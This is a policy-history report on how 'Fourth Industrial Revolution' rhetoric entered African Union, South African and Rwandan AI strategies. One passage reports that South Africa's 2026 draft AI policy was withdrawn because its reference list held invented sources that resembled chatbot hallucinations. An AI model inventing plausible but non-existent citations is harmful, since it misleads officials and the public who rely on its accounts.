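# How Fourth Industrial Revolution rhetoric shaped African national AI strategies

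## What is the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and how did the phrase reach African governments?

The Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, biotechnology and connected devices together amount to a new industrial revolution, after those of steam, electricity and computing. Klaus Schwab popularised the phrase from the end of 2015. He founded the World Economic Forum, a Swiss-based organisation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. African governments adopted the phrase quickly. By 2020 it appeared in the African Union's ten-year digital strategy and in the name of a South African presidential commission. It also appears in the documents behind the AI strategies of Rwanda, Nigeria and Kenya.

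Those strategies set out what the four governments want from AI and, to a lesser degree, what they fear from it. The phrase came with a theory of history and the backing of a well-connected organisation, so it may have shaped their choices, or it may have been little more than a fashionable heading. To judge which, we first need to know what Schwab meant by it.

### Schwab's definition

The phrase reached a wide audience within about six weeks. On 12 December 2015, the American journal *Foreign Affairs* published Schwab's essay *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2015), which predicted changes that would "fundamentally alter the way we live, work, and relate to one another". He repeated the sentence almost word for word in a book of the same title, which the World Economic Forum launched in mid-January 2016. The Forum's Davos meeting followed within days, under the theme "Mastering the Fourth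 Industrial Revolution", according to *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), the Forum's announcement of the book.

Schwab (2016), in *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*, the book, divided modern economic history as follows.

| Revolution | Dates | Driving technologies |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 1760 to 1840 | Steam engine, railways |
| Second | Late 19th to early 20th century | Electricity, assembly line |
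| Third | From the 1960s | Semiconductors, mainframe and personal computers, the internet |
| Fourth | From about 2000 | Mobile internet, small cheap sensors, AI and machine learning |

The last row is the contentious one because everything in it runs on the computers and networks in the row above. Schwab acknowledged that some academics saw only a continuation of the third revolution, but he gave three reasons for counting a fourth. The first was speed. He argued that change was now exponential, whereas earlier revolutions had been linear, because each new technology helps produce more capable ones. The second was scope, as he saw many technologies advancing at once and changing "who" people are as well as what they do. The third was that he expected the changes to transform whole systems, within and across countries, companies and industries.

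Schwab defines the fourth revolution by the "fusion" of technologies across the physical, digital and biological domains, not by any particular machine. His examples range from gene sequencing and nanotechnology to renewable energy and quantum computing. Whether such a revolution is under way remains in dispute, but the breadth of the definition matters more immediately for policy. A government can adopt the phrase without committing itself to anything on AI in particular, because AI is only one of many technologies it covers and almost any digital or industrial programme can be described the same way.

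Schwab's book also discusses poorer countries. He noted that nearly 1.3 billion people, 17% of the world, still lacked electricity and so had not fully experienced the second revolution. About 4 billion people, most of them in developing countries, had no internet access. But he also pointed out that the internet had spread across the globe in less than a decade, while the spindle, his emblem of the first revolution, took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe. He concluded that a society's readiness to embrace innovation is "a major determinant of progress". A finance minister in a country with unreliable electricity could read this as a warning that the earlier revolutions were incomplete or as encouragement to adopt new technology quickly. The African Union's digital planners leaned towards the second reading in their text.

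Schwab also said that one of his two main worries was the lack of "a consistent, positive and common narrative" about the revolution, which he thought was necessary to bring people along and avoid a popular backlash. He therefore set out to get the phrase into speeches and strategies.

He also worried about government, judging the institutions available for managing the spread of new technology "inadequate at best" and in some places absent. On inequality, he wrote that the largest gains go to innovators, investors and shareholders. In a separate passage, he illustrated how few workers digital businesses need to create wealth by comparing Detroit's three biggest companies in 1990 with Silicon Valley's three biggest in 2014. Their revenues were nearly the same, about $250 billion, but the Detroit companies employed 1.2 million people and the Californian ones 137,000. These passages are easy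 to forget when a minister uses the phrase in a speech about jobs. If a later strategy repeats the promise without the warnings, its drafters chose to leave them out.

Schwab insisted in the book that technology is not an outside force beyond human control, yet he also described momentous change as coming "inevitably so". Readers who stress control will ask what kind of change to permit, while those who stress inevitability will mostly ask how to prepare for it.

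### Germany's Industrie 4.0

The idea of a fourth industrial revolution was circulating before Schwab's essay. On 1 April 2011, Kagermann, Wahlster and Wolf-Dieter Lukas published an article with "Towards the 4th Industrial Revolution" in its title (Kagermann and Wahlster, *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0*, 2022). Two days later, Chancellor Angela Merkel adopted their term "Industrie 4.0" in her opening speech at the Hanover Fair, a large trade show for industrial technology.

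The German idea was much narrower than Schwab's. It concerned factories in which sensors and software link every machine and half-finished product to a digital model of itself. Software compares what each product still needs with what each machine can do and routes the product accordingly, so a plant can make small batches or single customised items at a competitive price. Kagermann and Wahlster wanted to make the German economy more resilient after the global financial crisis, and they say trade unions were closely involved from the start. In *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2013), co-published by acatech, the German national academy of science and engineering, the initiative's working group based its case partly on Germany's leading position in manufacturing equipment and its skill in managing complex industrial processes.

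Schwab cited Industrie 4.0 in his book and described the scope of his own concept as "much wider". But people often treat the two terms as synonyms, according to *The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Shaping a New Era*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*.

Industrie 4.0 was a plan for Germany, which has many factories and sells factory equipment to other countries. Kagermann and Wahlster claim that every smart factory in the world uses European components. A country that buys such equipment has different interests from one that exports it. Schwab's definition does not assume an industrial base, so African governments with little manufacturing could claim a place in the revolution as readily as Germany could. This probably helped the phrase spread, but it also meant that ministries adopting it got very little guidance on what to build.

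### What a framing does

Framing a subject means emphasizing some of its features over others, which makes certain responses look natural. Suppose a public hospital could buy AI software that reads chest X-rays. A health minister who thinks of AI as a revolution will ask how soon the country can have it, fund training and local start-ups, and worry most about delay. A minister who thinks of AI as a utility, like water or electricity, will ask which clinics have access, at what price, and who keeps the service running, and will probably regulate prices and require service to rural districts. A minister who thinks of AI as a hazard, like a new medicine before trials have shown it to be safe, will want tests before purchase, a record of errors, and an authority with the power to withdraw the product.

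The software is the same in every case. A careful ministry would ask all of these questions, but money and staff are limited, and ministries tend to devote most of both to whichever question comes first.

The 4IR framing presents AI as part of a worldwide revolution that a country must join quickly or be left behind. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, used this framing in October 2018 at the launch of the Forum's Indian centre, in a speech that Schwab (2019) quoted approvingly in a *Foreword* to an issue of the same Columbia journal. Modi said India had been under colonial rule during the first and second revolutions and was struggling with the problems of independence during the third, but would "not remain untouched by the fourth industrial revolution". He turned Schwab's numbered sequence into a history of exclusion that India now had a chance to put right. Many African leaders could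 give nearly the same speech about their own countries, though the leader of a country that industrialised early, such as Germany, probably could not.

### Strategies, laws and kinds of risk

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals and plans for AI. It binds nobody outside government, and a later minister can let it lapse without repealing anything. A policy states the course that a government has decided to follow, and officials are supposed to act on it. The two labels overlap in practice. An annex to the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) lists Rwanda among the countries with a stand-alone AI strategy, although Rwanda's document is titled "National AI Policy". A law differs from both because a legislature passes it, courts apply it, and a company that breaks it can face a penalty.

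The same difference exists at the continental level. The African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data is a treaty. Member states agreed on its text in 2014, but it entered into force only on 8 June 2023, and it binds the states that have ratified it. The Continental AI Strategy needed no ratification and creates no comparable duties. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, by Future of Privacy Forum analysts Akana and King'ori, describes it as "a guiding light" for countries developing their own AI rules. The African Union leaves member states to "domesticate" the strategy, its term for turning continental recommendations into national ones.

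Official documents often confuse AI ethics with oversight. In the African strategies, *AI ethics* refers to principles such as fairness, privacy, transparency and inclusion. *Oversight* means the bodies and powers that can inspect, correct or stop an AI system or its operator. A country can have many ethical principles and very little oversight. For instance, a bank may promise that its lending software treats women fairly, while no regulator has the right to examine the software to check.

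*AI safety* is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, made by a few companies, mostly in the United States and China. *Frontier risk* is the severe harm such models could cause or enable, such as large cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The African Union's 2024 strategy touches on all three, though very unevenly.

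### How the phrase travelled

The World Economic Forum brought the phrase to Africa through its regional summit, the World Economic Forum on Africa. The May 2016 summit in Kigali, held four months after the Davos meeting on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, took digital transformation as its theme. The September 2019 summit in Cape Town used the phrase in its official title, "Shaping Inclusive Growth and Shared Futures in the Fourth Industrial Revolution". Heads of state and ministers attend these meetings, and the same people later commission or sign national strategies. Their attendance shows that they heard the phrase, but it is much weaker evidence that they changed a decision because of it.

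The Forum also created institutions with the phrase in their name. It opened its first Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR) in San Francisco in 2017, then built a network of centres in other countries, usually in partnership with a host government or local institution. The centres work with officials and companies to draft and test rules for particular technologies, such as drones or AI. Rwanda has a centre that, according to the African Union, supports the use of AI in government. A centre is a stronger channel than a summit because its staff keep working on projects between meetings. It also gives the host government a reason to keep using the vocabulary.

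Development institutions used the phrase too. In 2018, the African Development Bank, which lends to African governments, reviewed what emerging technologies meant for its work on energy, industry, regional integration and well-being. The resulting report, *Unlocking the Potential of 4th Industrial Revolution in Africa*, recommends a coordinated regional vision and more adaptive regulation, among other things. By then, a civil servant could pick up the phrase from a lender's report without having read Schwab or been to Davos.

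The African Union worked through a committee of ministers responsible for communication and information technology. At its session in Egypt in October 2019, the committee issued a declaration (African Union, 2019) that called for the adoption of a digital transformation strategy for 2020 to 2030. The committee also asked member states to set up a working group on AI to study a common African position, a continent-wide plan for building skills, and a think tank to assess projects. The Executive Council, a higher body made up of representatives of the member states, endorsed the digital strategy in Addis Ababa in 2020, but the AI strategy took more than four years longer.

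### The wording of the African Union texts

In the introduction to *The Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa (2020-2030)*, the African Union declared that African countries were ready for a common response "to reap the benefits of the fourth industrial revolution". The introduction does not define the revolution or mention Schwab. Just before the quoted sentence, the African Union argued that Africa has "fewer legacy challenges" than other regions, adopts digital solutions faster out of necessity, and so faces "a leapfrogging opportunity". Leapfrogging means skipping a stage of development by going straight to a newer technology, as many Africans did when they bought mobile phones without ever having a landline.

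The phrase recurs in several of the sectoral chapters, worded slightly differently each time. In the chapter on industry, private companies are to help in "moving the continent into the fourth Industrial revolution". In the one on trade, digitalisation is a chance to "leap frog and participate in the 4th industrialization revolution". The passage on education includes a recommendation to "take advantage of the fourth Industrial revolution", which the drafters attribute to the continental education strategy for 2016 to 2025. Postal workers are said to need "the required skills for the industrial revolution 4.0", which combines Schwab's label with the German one. Such loose wording suggests that the drafters were using a familiar expression rather than a particular theory of industrial revolutions.

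AI has a modest place in the African Union's *Draft Digital Transformation Strategy for Africa*. It heads a list of leapfrogging technologies that also includes drones, blockchain and 3D printing, just before the sentence about the fourth industrial revolution. Elsewhere, AI appears among the skills that Africans should learn and, alongside the internet of things and 5G, among the technologies that regulators should prepare for. The concrete targets are instead affordable internet access for everyone by 2030, a digital legal identity for 99.9% of people, and online training in basic digital skills for 300 million people a year by 2025. These are the aims of a connectivity programme, and most of them would make sense without any reference to a fourth industrial revolution.

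The African Union developed the strategy with the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the Smart Africa alliance, the African Development Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and the World Bank, among others. The Forum is not among the partners named in the strategy. It may still have had an influence, since several of the partners had already adopted its vocabulary, but its absence suggests that the phrase reached the strategy indirectly.

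The Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024, with implementation planned for 2025 to 2030. The strategy's main argument does not use the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution", which appears only in a footnote giving the title of the African Development Bank's report and in an annex on national strategies. The annex names Rwanda's centre and reports that other countries, such as Kenya, South Africa and Uganda, were dealing with AI together with other emerging technologies or "in the context of the Fourth Industrial Revolution". By this account, those countries treated AI policy as part of the Fourth Industrial Revolution before they had separate AI strategies.

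When the African Union writes in its own voice in the 2024 text, it prefers "AI revolution". The commissioner who wrote the foreword wants Africa to become "an integral participant in the AI revolution". The call for action starts from the premise that Africa should be "well prepared for the AI Revolution", and one guiding principle is to use that revolution's opportunities to empower African women. The 2024 text also describes the aim of the 2020 strategy as securing the benefits of "the digital revolution", although the introduction to that strategy had named the Fourth Industrial Revolution.

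The African Union does not explain the change of label, so any account of it is a guess, but there are plausible causes that have little to do with Schwab. By 2024 governments were treating generative AI, which produces text and images on request, as a subject in its own right, and the drafters refer to it throughout. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, provided the technical support, and its member states had agreed a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The drafters also took their headline economic estimates from a study by the consultancy PwC with "Exploiting the AI Revolution" in its title.

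Much of the older framing survived the change. The African Union still describes a large potential gain and a risk of falling behind, which it now calls an "AI divide" between Africa and the rest of the world. It calculates that generative AI could add $110 billion to $220 billion a year to African GDP if the continent captured 5% of the gains that the consultancy McKinsey projects for the world, but admits in the same paragraph that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking". The strategy also makes reducing risk one of its main focus areas and discusses bias, surveillance and the loss of indigenous knowledge at some length. Counting how often "4IR" occurs is therefore a poor way to measure the framing's influence, because a text can keep the urgency without the phrase, or use the phrase but say little that depends on it.

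### What has become of the phrase

The phrase is still used in Africa, but in passing. A week after the Accra meeting, ITWeb Africa (2024), a technology news site, described the 2020 digital strategy as a way to leapfrog older stages of development and take part in "the fourth industrial revolution". The glossary of the African Union's Digital Education Strategy also includes the abbreviation "4IR". More recent descriptions of AI policy tend not to use the phrase. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policies worldwide, opens its catalogue entry on the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) with socio-economic transformation and sustainable development.

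The Forum has partly moved on from the phrase. Its Davos meeting of January 2025 had the theme "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", a label that Schwab had begun to promote the year before. This label centres on AI, which was one technology among many under the old one. But it is too early to say that the new label has replaced the old one. The theme for January 2026, "A Spirit of Dialogue", contained neither expression, and the C4IR network kept its name after the Forum began to speak of an Intelligent Age. Governments that host its centres therefore still have institutions named after the Fourth Industrial Revolution, even if their ministers now use other terms.

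## How did the phrase enter South Africa's AI policy?

South Africa gave the phrase a more official place than the African Union did. In 2019 it set up a Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution (PC4IR), chaired by the head of state, and in October 2020 it published the commission's report in the Government Gazette, the state's official journal. The country's AI policy draws on that report. The commission recommended an AI institute, which opened in 2022. The communications department, which had supplied the commission's secretariat, wrote a National AI Policy Framework in 2024 and a draft National AI Policy in 2026. By then the phrase appeared in only a few lines of the draft's opening sections, although the fear of falling behind remained. The minister withdrew the draft sixteen days after its publication because its reference list contained sources that did not exist.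 As of early December 2026, nothing had replaced it.

### The commission and its task

President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution in his 2018 State of the Nation Address. The communications department drew up terms of reference that December and invited applications, and about 700 people applied. The commission's *Summary Report and Recommendations* (2020) gives the number of commissioners as 33 in remarks by Stella Ndabeni-Abrahams, then the minister responsible, but as 30 in its executive summary. The commissioners took office in April 2019, with Tshilidzi Marwala, vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, as deputy chair. Ramaphosa was the chair, but he delegated the role to Ndabeni-Abrahams and told her to find the resources. Some came from outside the state, and the commission thanked the mobile operators MTN and Vodacom,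 and the universities of Johannesburg and Pretoria, for their help with its "resourcing needs".

The commission's job was to advise on policies that would make South Africa a "smart, connected and competitive global player", according to the Presidency's statement on its first findings, *President receives draft Diagnostic Report on 4IR*. The commission also had to advise on using technology to grow the economy and create jobs.

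The terms of reference listed nine tasks. The first was to produce an integrated national strategy, with detailed measures to make agriculture, finance, mining, manufacturing, communications technology and science globally competitive. The commission was also to advise on research, skills, infrastructure, small businesses and innovation, and the digital divide, and on how to fund the programme, coordinate it and measure its effects. None of the nine mentions AI. The only harm from new technology they mention is the digital divide, although Ramaphosa wrote in his preface that the commission was there to advise on "both the opportunities and risks".

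The commissioners divided into eight workstreams:

- infrastructure and resources
- science, technology and innovation
- economic and social impact
- human capital and the future of work
- industrialisation and commercialisation
- policy and legal
- capital markets and financing
- integration, programme management and communications

The terms of reference assigned to the policy and legal workstream covered the digital divide and the coordination of 4IR programmes. Even this workstream had no explicit brief to regulate technology.

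The government was using the phrase abroad before the commission had finished. *A national strategy for harnessing the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a Brookings essay in the government's voice, opens by calling the revolution "the great tectonic shift of our time". It sets out three aims: to respond quickly, to become more competitive, and to prepare citizens for technological change and "where necessary" shield them from its harmful effects.

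Marwala and Ndabeni-Abrahams handed the report to Ramaphosa on 6 August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Presidency's *Presidential Commission on 4IR presents recommendations to President Ramaphosa* (2020) records that Ramaphosa now wanted "4IR as a pivot for economic recovery". The commission's tasks in 2019 had not included recovery from a pandemic, but the concept of 4IR was broad enough to cover it.

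### How the commission understood the revolution

The commission took the idea from Schwab. Its footnotes cite his *Foreign Affairs* essay and the World Economic Forum's web page for his book, and it followed him in insisting that the fourth revolution is "not an extension of the third industrial revolution". It was inconsistent about whether the revolution differed from Industry 4.0, the German version of the idea. One chapter opens by treating the two as the same, but the summary calls a distinction between them "essential".

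The commission then wrote its own definition, which it described as human-centric. It defined the revolution as an era in which people use "smart, connected and converged Cyber, Physical and Biological systems", together with smart business models, "to define and reshape the social, economic and political spheres". This kept Schwab's fusion of technologies but made people the actors. The change in emphasis fits the commission's warning that pursuing technology "purely for the sake of it would be a lost opportunity". But the definition is as loose a guide to spending as Schwab's. The commission's proposals ranged from a regional satellite to a digital state bank, and it argued that South Africa had a role in the revolution as a supplier of fluorspar, a mineral used in making batteries.

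The commission based its case for urgency on history. It argued that South Africa had not taken an active part in the first three revolutions and had grown more slowly as a result. By its reckoning, steam engines reached the country sixty years after their invention in Britain, and the internet took about seven years to arrive. The commission concluded, "We cannot afford to lose on benefiting from the current industrial revolution", although the figures could also be read as reassuring, since the delay had shrunk a great deal. To show that the country was capable of more, it pointed to Mapungubwe, a southern African kingdom that mined gold and traded it internationally in the twelfth century. India's prime minister had made much the same argument in 2018. Ramaphosa went further. In a passage that the commission printed twice and set in large type, he warned that without adaptation "the promise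 of our nation's birth will forever remain unfulfilled".

The commission addressed the objection that a country which had missed three industrial revolutions should be modest about the fourth. It answered that borders now matter less and that the speed of change makes opportunities easier to reach. It also conceded that many South African industries were "still operating in the 3IR space", and that acceleration without attention to inequality could widen the gap between rich and poor.

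The commission treated AI as important but subordinate to the 4IR, calling it "a bedrock technology in the 4IR" alongside biotechnology, 3D printing, blockchain and others. It noticed that most of other countries' national strategies published since 2017 were about AI, so its summary highlighted countries with a different emphasis, such as Germany and Malaysia (manufacturing) and Singapore (digital government). South Africa's main statement on the 4IR in 2020 therefore did not focus on AI policy, although other governments were writing AI policies at the time.

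Not all of the government embraced the phrase. The commission complained that the trade department's industrial plan treated 4IR as "a component rather than a central feature" of the future economy and was still organised around cars, clothing, plastics and other established industries. But rather than propose new goals, the commission tied 4IR to the National Development Plan, the country's existing programme for ending poverty and reducing unemployment and inequality by 2030.

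The framing did, however, affect what the commission said about regulation. The commission repeated a World Economic Forum suggestion that industry self-regulation could speed up the governance of new technology, and thought South Africa might explore it. It wanted experts and others to shape the legal framework so that laws "do not slow down the uptake of 4IR". It was not hostile to rules, and elsewhere listed attention to regulation and ethics among the lessons from other countries. But its wording reflects the idea that being late is the main danger, which makes a law that causes delay look like a bad law.

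### Eight recommendations

The gazetted report contains three different lists of main recommendations. The executive summary has eight items, including a national data centre and a cybersecurity institute. The final chapter has seven, including platforms for citizen participation. The summary report has a different set of eight, which is the closest to what the Presidency announced in August 2020.

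| Recommendation | What the commission asked for |
|---|---|
| Human capital | Education and training built from short, stackable qualifications |
| AI institute | Research, applications and training in AI |
| Advanced manufacturing | State-led research on manufacturing and new materials |
| Data | Secure and standardised public data, with anonymised sets open to others |
| Future industries | Subsidies and tax breaks for firms that adopt advanced technologies |
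| Infrastructure | Faster building of digital networks and computing, planned together with power, water and roads |
| Legislation | A review of existing laws, and scientific training for legislators |
| Coordination | A council to oversee the programme across government, business and labour |

The commission also made a longer list of lesser proposals, one of which would have made funding for workplace training depend on the 4IR label. Once it was decided what counted as 4IR, the public authorities that fund this training would spend 20% of their budgets on 4IR-related initiatives at first, and their entire budgets by 2028.

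Ndabeni-Abrahams wrote in 2020 that her department had already begun an implementation plan with milestones and deadlines. Of the commission's recommendations, the AI institute has the clearest result, probably followed by data, because the government adopted a National Data and Cloud Policy in 2024. The OECD's *Presidential Commission on the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a catalogue entry, describes that policy's aims as better public services and a data-driven digital economy, which is close to what the commission wanted. But many other governments were writing data policies by then, so the similar aims don't prove that the policy came from the commission's work.

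The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) again listed poor connectivity, weak digital literacy and "outdated regulatory frameworks" as obstacles, six years after the commission had proposed to remove them. It also proposed a new national AI commission, which suggests that the coordination problem remained. Companies can deduct 150% of their spending on approved research, but that tax break is older than the earlier commission. Advanced manufacturing resurfaced as a theme of the Forum's South African centre.

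### The AI institute

The commission wanted AI research and implementation to be "embedded within the state", with training for different parts of society. The final chapter of its report describes a more unusual version, a "creative" institute for AI, data analytics, blockchain and cybersecurity that might also run a continental scheme to pay musicians their royalties within 24 hours.

The Artificial Intelligence Institute of South Africa opened on 30 November 2022 as a partnership between the communications department, the University of Johannesburg and Tshwane University of Technology. The South African Government's *Launch of the Artificial Intelligence (Ai) Institute of South Africa* presents the institute as fulfilling one of the commission's recommendations. According to the University of Johannesburg's *UJ, TUT and Department of Communications and Digital Technologies launch AI Institute*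 (2022), Marwala agreed, telling the audience that such an institute "sat at the heart of our strategy". He had helped to write the recommendation and now led one of the two universities that carried it out. His counterpart at Tshwane, Tinyiko Maluleke, spoke of not being left behind in the wave of 4IR.

The institute is the best evidence that the commission changed something. The commission recommended it, the link was publicly acknowledged, and the launch came only about two years after the report. Universities host the hubs, whereas the commission had wanted the capability inside the state, but the purpose stayed the same. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported when the Tshwane hub opened that it would serve as a base for research and for AI applications in health, farming, finance, mining, manufacturing and government. This work concerns the adoption of AI and gives the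 institute no power over those who use it.

The institute kept growing for a while. *SA opens Africa's first military-focused AI hub* (Mzekandaba, 2024) reported in May that it had added a defence hub at the South African Military Academy. Such openings show that the institute attracted partners, but they are poor evidence of what it achieved. In the foreword to the 2026 draft, the department's acting director-general was still promising "the creation of AI hubs and supercomputing facilities", this time for start-ups and small firms.

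### South Africa's C4IR

South Africa also hosts a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the plan for it dates from the same time as the commission. *South Africa and World Economic Forum announce intention*, published in April 2019 by the CSIR, the state's main research council, announced that the country would join the Forum's network through an affiliate centre, as China, India and Japan had done. The CSIR became the host in 2021. Its page *Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution South Africa* describes a hub that helps companies develop governance frameworks for their inventions and "influence regulatory policy", and helps government write policy that will speed up adoption.

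In January 2025 the World Economic Forum announced a new South African centre at the University of Pretoria. The centre's formal name does not include the phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Engineering News' *WEF Centre for Industry and Technology South Africa to be hosted* lists its two concerns as decarbonisation and digitalisation across industries. The Forum's *South Africa Centre for Industry and Technology (SACIT)* lists three fields of work: advanced manufacturing and supply chains, energy and materials, and skills and inclusion. AI is not one of them, though it could be part of any of the three.

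The Forum's ideas clearly reached the 2026 draft AI policy, but the documented route was through the commission. There is little evidence that the Forum influenced the policy through the centre, despite the centre's mandate to influence regulation. When the department explained how it had written the draft, it credited the commission's report, comparisons with other countries, and consultations with universities, business and civil society. It did not name the centre.

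### From a revolution to a technology

The National AI Policy Framework of 2024 was a step towards a full AI policy. The department dates it to August 2024 and the OECD to October. The OECD summarises its aims as economic growth, the well-being of society and a leading position for South Africa in AI innovation. These aims are close to the commission's ambitions of 2020, with AI replacing 4IR. The framework drew 32 submissions, and the department based the draft policy on both, along with consultations within government.

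Cabinet approved the 86-page draft in March 2026, and the department published it for comment on 10 April. The department described it as "a work-in-progress" and an indication of current thinking, so it was not settled policy even before the withdrawal.

The opening sections mention the commission briefly and respectfully. The department lists the commission's report among the national initiatives that the policy should help to realise, and mentions "the integration of insights from the PC4IR Report" in its account of the drafting. In the section on objectives, it describes the revolution as a fusion of technologies "blurring the lines between the physical, digital, and biological spheres". Those words come almost verbatim from Schwab's 2015 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. The department cites no source for them, or for its claim in the next sentence that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to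 the world economy by 2030.

The phrase therefore survived in its original wording, but the argument no longer depended on it. The department introduced AI as a "strategic general-purpose technology", an economist's term for a technology, such as electricity, that is used in nearly every industry. This description requires no theory about numbered revolutions. In 2020 the commission had wanted one national 4IR strategy under one council, but in 2026 the department reasoned that AI has too many uses for a single policy to cover, and proposed that working groups for energy, transport, manufacturing and other sectors write their own. The draft still centralised some functions in new national bodies, including a regulatory authority, an ombudsperson and a safety institute (Business Report, 2026).

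| | Commission, 2020 | Draft AI policy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is new | "a new epoch in social and economic life" | A "strategic general-purpose technology" |
| Place of AI | "a bedrock technology in the 4IR" | "At the core of 4IR" |
| The danger | "falling behind" | "falling behind" |
| The burden of history | Little part in three industrial revolutions | The digital divide, inequality left by apartheid, slow institutions |
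| The vision | A "globally competitive, inclusive and shared economy" | "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa" |

The third row matters most for the question of influence. The department warned that without a coherent policy South Africa "risks falling behind in leveraging AI", and later that the country must keep pace with the world to stay competitive. These warnings repeat the 4IR framing without using the label. The account of history did change, and it improved because it now points to problems a ministry can address, such as the price of data or an obsolete statute, instead of to having missed the steam age.

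Fourth Industrial Revolution language was still in use outside the policy text. In April 2026, Deputy President Paul Mashatile discussed the draft at the opening of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution (4IR) lab" for training artisans in Mpumalanga province, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews.

### The fictitious references

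The draft passed several checks before it was published. On 24 February 2026 the department told Parliament that the draft had cleared a socio-economic impact assessment, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026). Cabinet then approved it. Two weeks after publication, the news site News24 discovered that some academic sources in the reference list were "completely fictitious", in the words of ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). At least 6 of the 67 references did not exist. They looked like hallucinations, the plausible but fake sources that AI chatbots sometimes invent.

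Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, confirmed the finding after internal inquiries and withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure "has compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". Whitehead (2026) took the headline *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* from Malatsi's later explanation and called that explanation the clearest account so far of what had happened. In May, the department briefed Parliament's communications committee on its internal investigation. ITWeb reported that the committee was unhappy with both the explanation and the steps taken since.

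Formally withdrawing the policy took longer than announcing its withdrawal. On 5 June, Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, the minister in the Presidency, who had opened the AI institute as communications minister in 2022, announced that Cabinet had approved the withdrawal. She said in SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) that the purpose was to rework the policy so that it "establishes national standards on the ethical use of AI". A notice in the Government Gazette withdrew the draft "in its entirety" on 12 June. The deadline for public comment had been 10 June, so the draft formally remained open for comment for the whole period.

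After this episode, the draft's wording is still good evidence of what the department was willing to publish and Cabinet to approve, but weaker evidence of what officials believed. If somebody used a chatbot to compile the references, they may also have used one for some of the prose. Schwab's often-repeated sentence about blurred lines is the sort of thing a chatbot would supply, though nobody has shown that one did. The draft's mentions of the commission's report are more reliable evidence, because they describe the department's own history.

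### The wait for a new draft

The original timetable was already out of date when the draft appeared, because it had the department finalising the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days earlier. Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *Government sets target for ‘revised’ AI policy* that the department set new targets in May 2026, with a revised version to go before Cabinet by November and open for comment by January 2027. Malatsi wanted to avoid a long policy vacuum.

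Those dates slipped too. By September he was promising the new draft by March, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that at the end of October the drafting team was working towards a 30 November deadline, with Cabinet due to receive the text by March 2027 and public comment only after that. Two days later, Whitehead (2026) reported in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* that the department will keep the text private until Cabinet has approved it for comment.

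Parliament has not seen the redraft either. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in late November the officials responsible for it told the communications committee they had no mandate to brief it, while members considered whether the country needs a dedicated AI Act, which, unlike a policy, would bind companies. On 1 December, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026) still treated the contents of the new policy as undecided. Until Cabinet releases the redraft, the 2024 framework is the government's most recent general statement on AI that it has not withdrawn.

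## How did the phrase enter Rwanda's AI policy?

The phrase "Fourth Industrial Revolution" entered Rwanda's AI policy mainly as the name of an institution. In January 2020 the government agreed with the World Economic Forum to set up a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Kigali, known as C4IR Rwanda. The centre then took part in preparing the 2021 data protection law and the 2023 National AI Policy. The Forum's South African centre, by contrast, had hardly any visible influence on AI policy there. In the published version of Rwanda's policy, the phrase occurs only in the centre's name. Counting uses of the phrase is therefore little help, and it makes more sense to look at who drafted the policy and what the centre has done since.

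### From Davos to Kigali

Officials signed the agreement at the Forum's annual meeting in Davos, according to the OECD's *Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (C4IR)* (2025), a catalogue entry that Rwanda's contact point submitted. The centre officially launched on 31 March 2022, long after it had started work. Alain Ndayishimiye, one of its project leads, said in *Inside Rwanda's Centre for Fourth Industrial Revolution*, an article on the ICT ministry's website that predates the launch, that the centre would develop rules to "accelerate the benefits" of technologies such as AI. He said it also had a mandate to reduce their risks.

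Paula Ingabire, the ICT minister, called the centre a "do-tank" in an interview with The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, on the day of the launch. She cited Rwanda's draft drone policy, which had allowed the delivery company Zipline to run a pilot in the country, as a precedent for this hands-on approach. She wanted Rwanda to become a "proof-of-concept hub" where companies and governments test new technology together with the rules for it.

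The government chose AI and data as the centre's two subjects. Ingabire explained that the choice reflected national priorities and that AI and data were the foundation for "other 4IR technologies". The agenda was much narrower than that of South Africa's commission, and it meant the Forum's centre worked on AI policy from the beginning.

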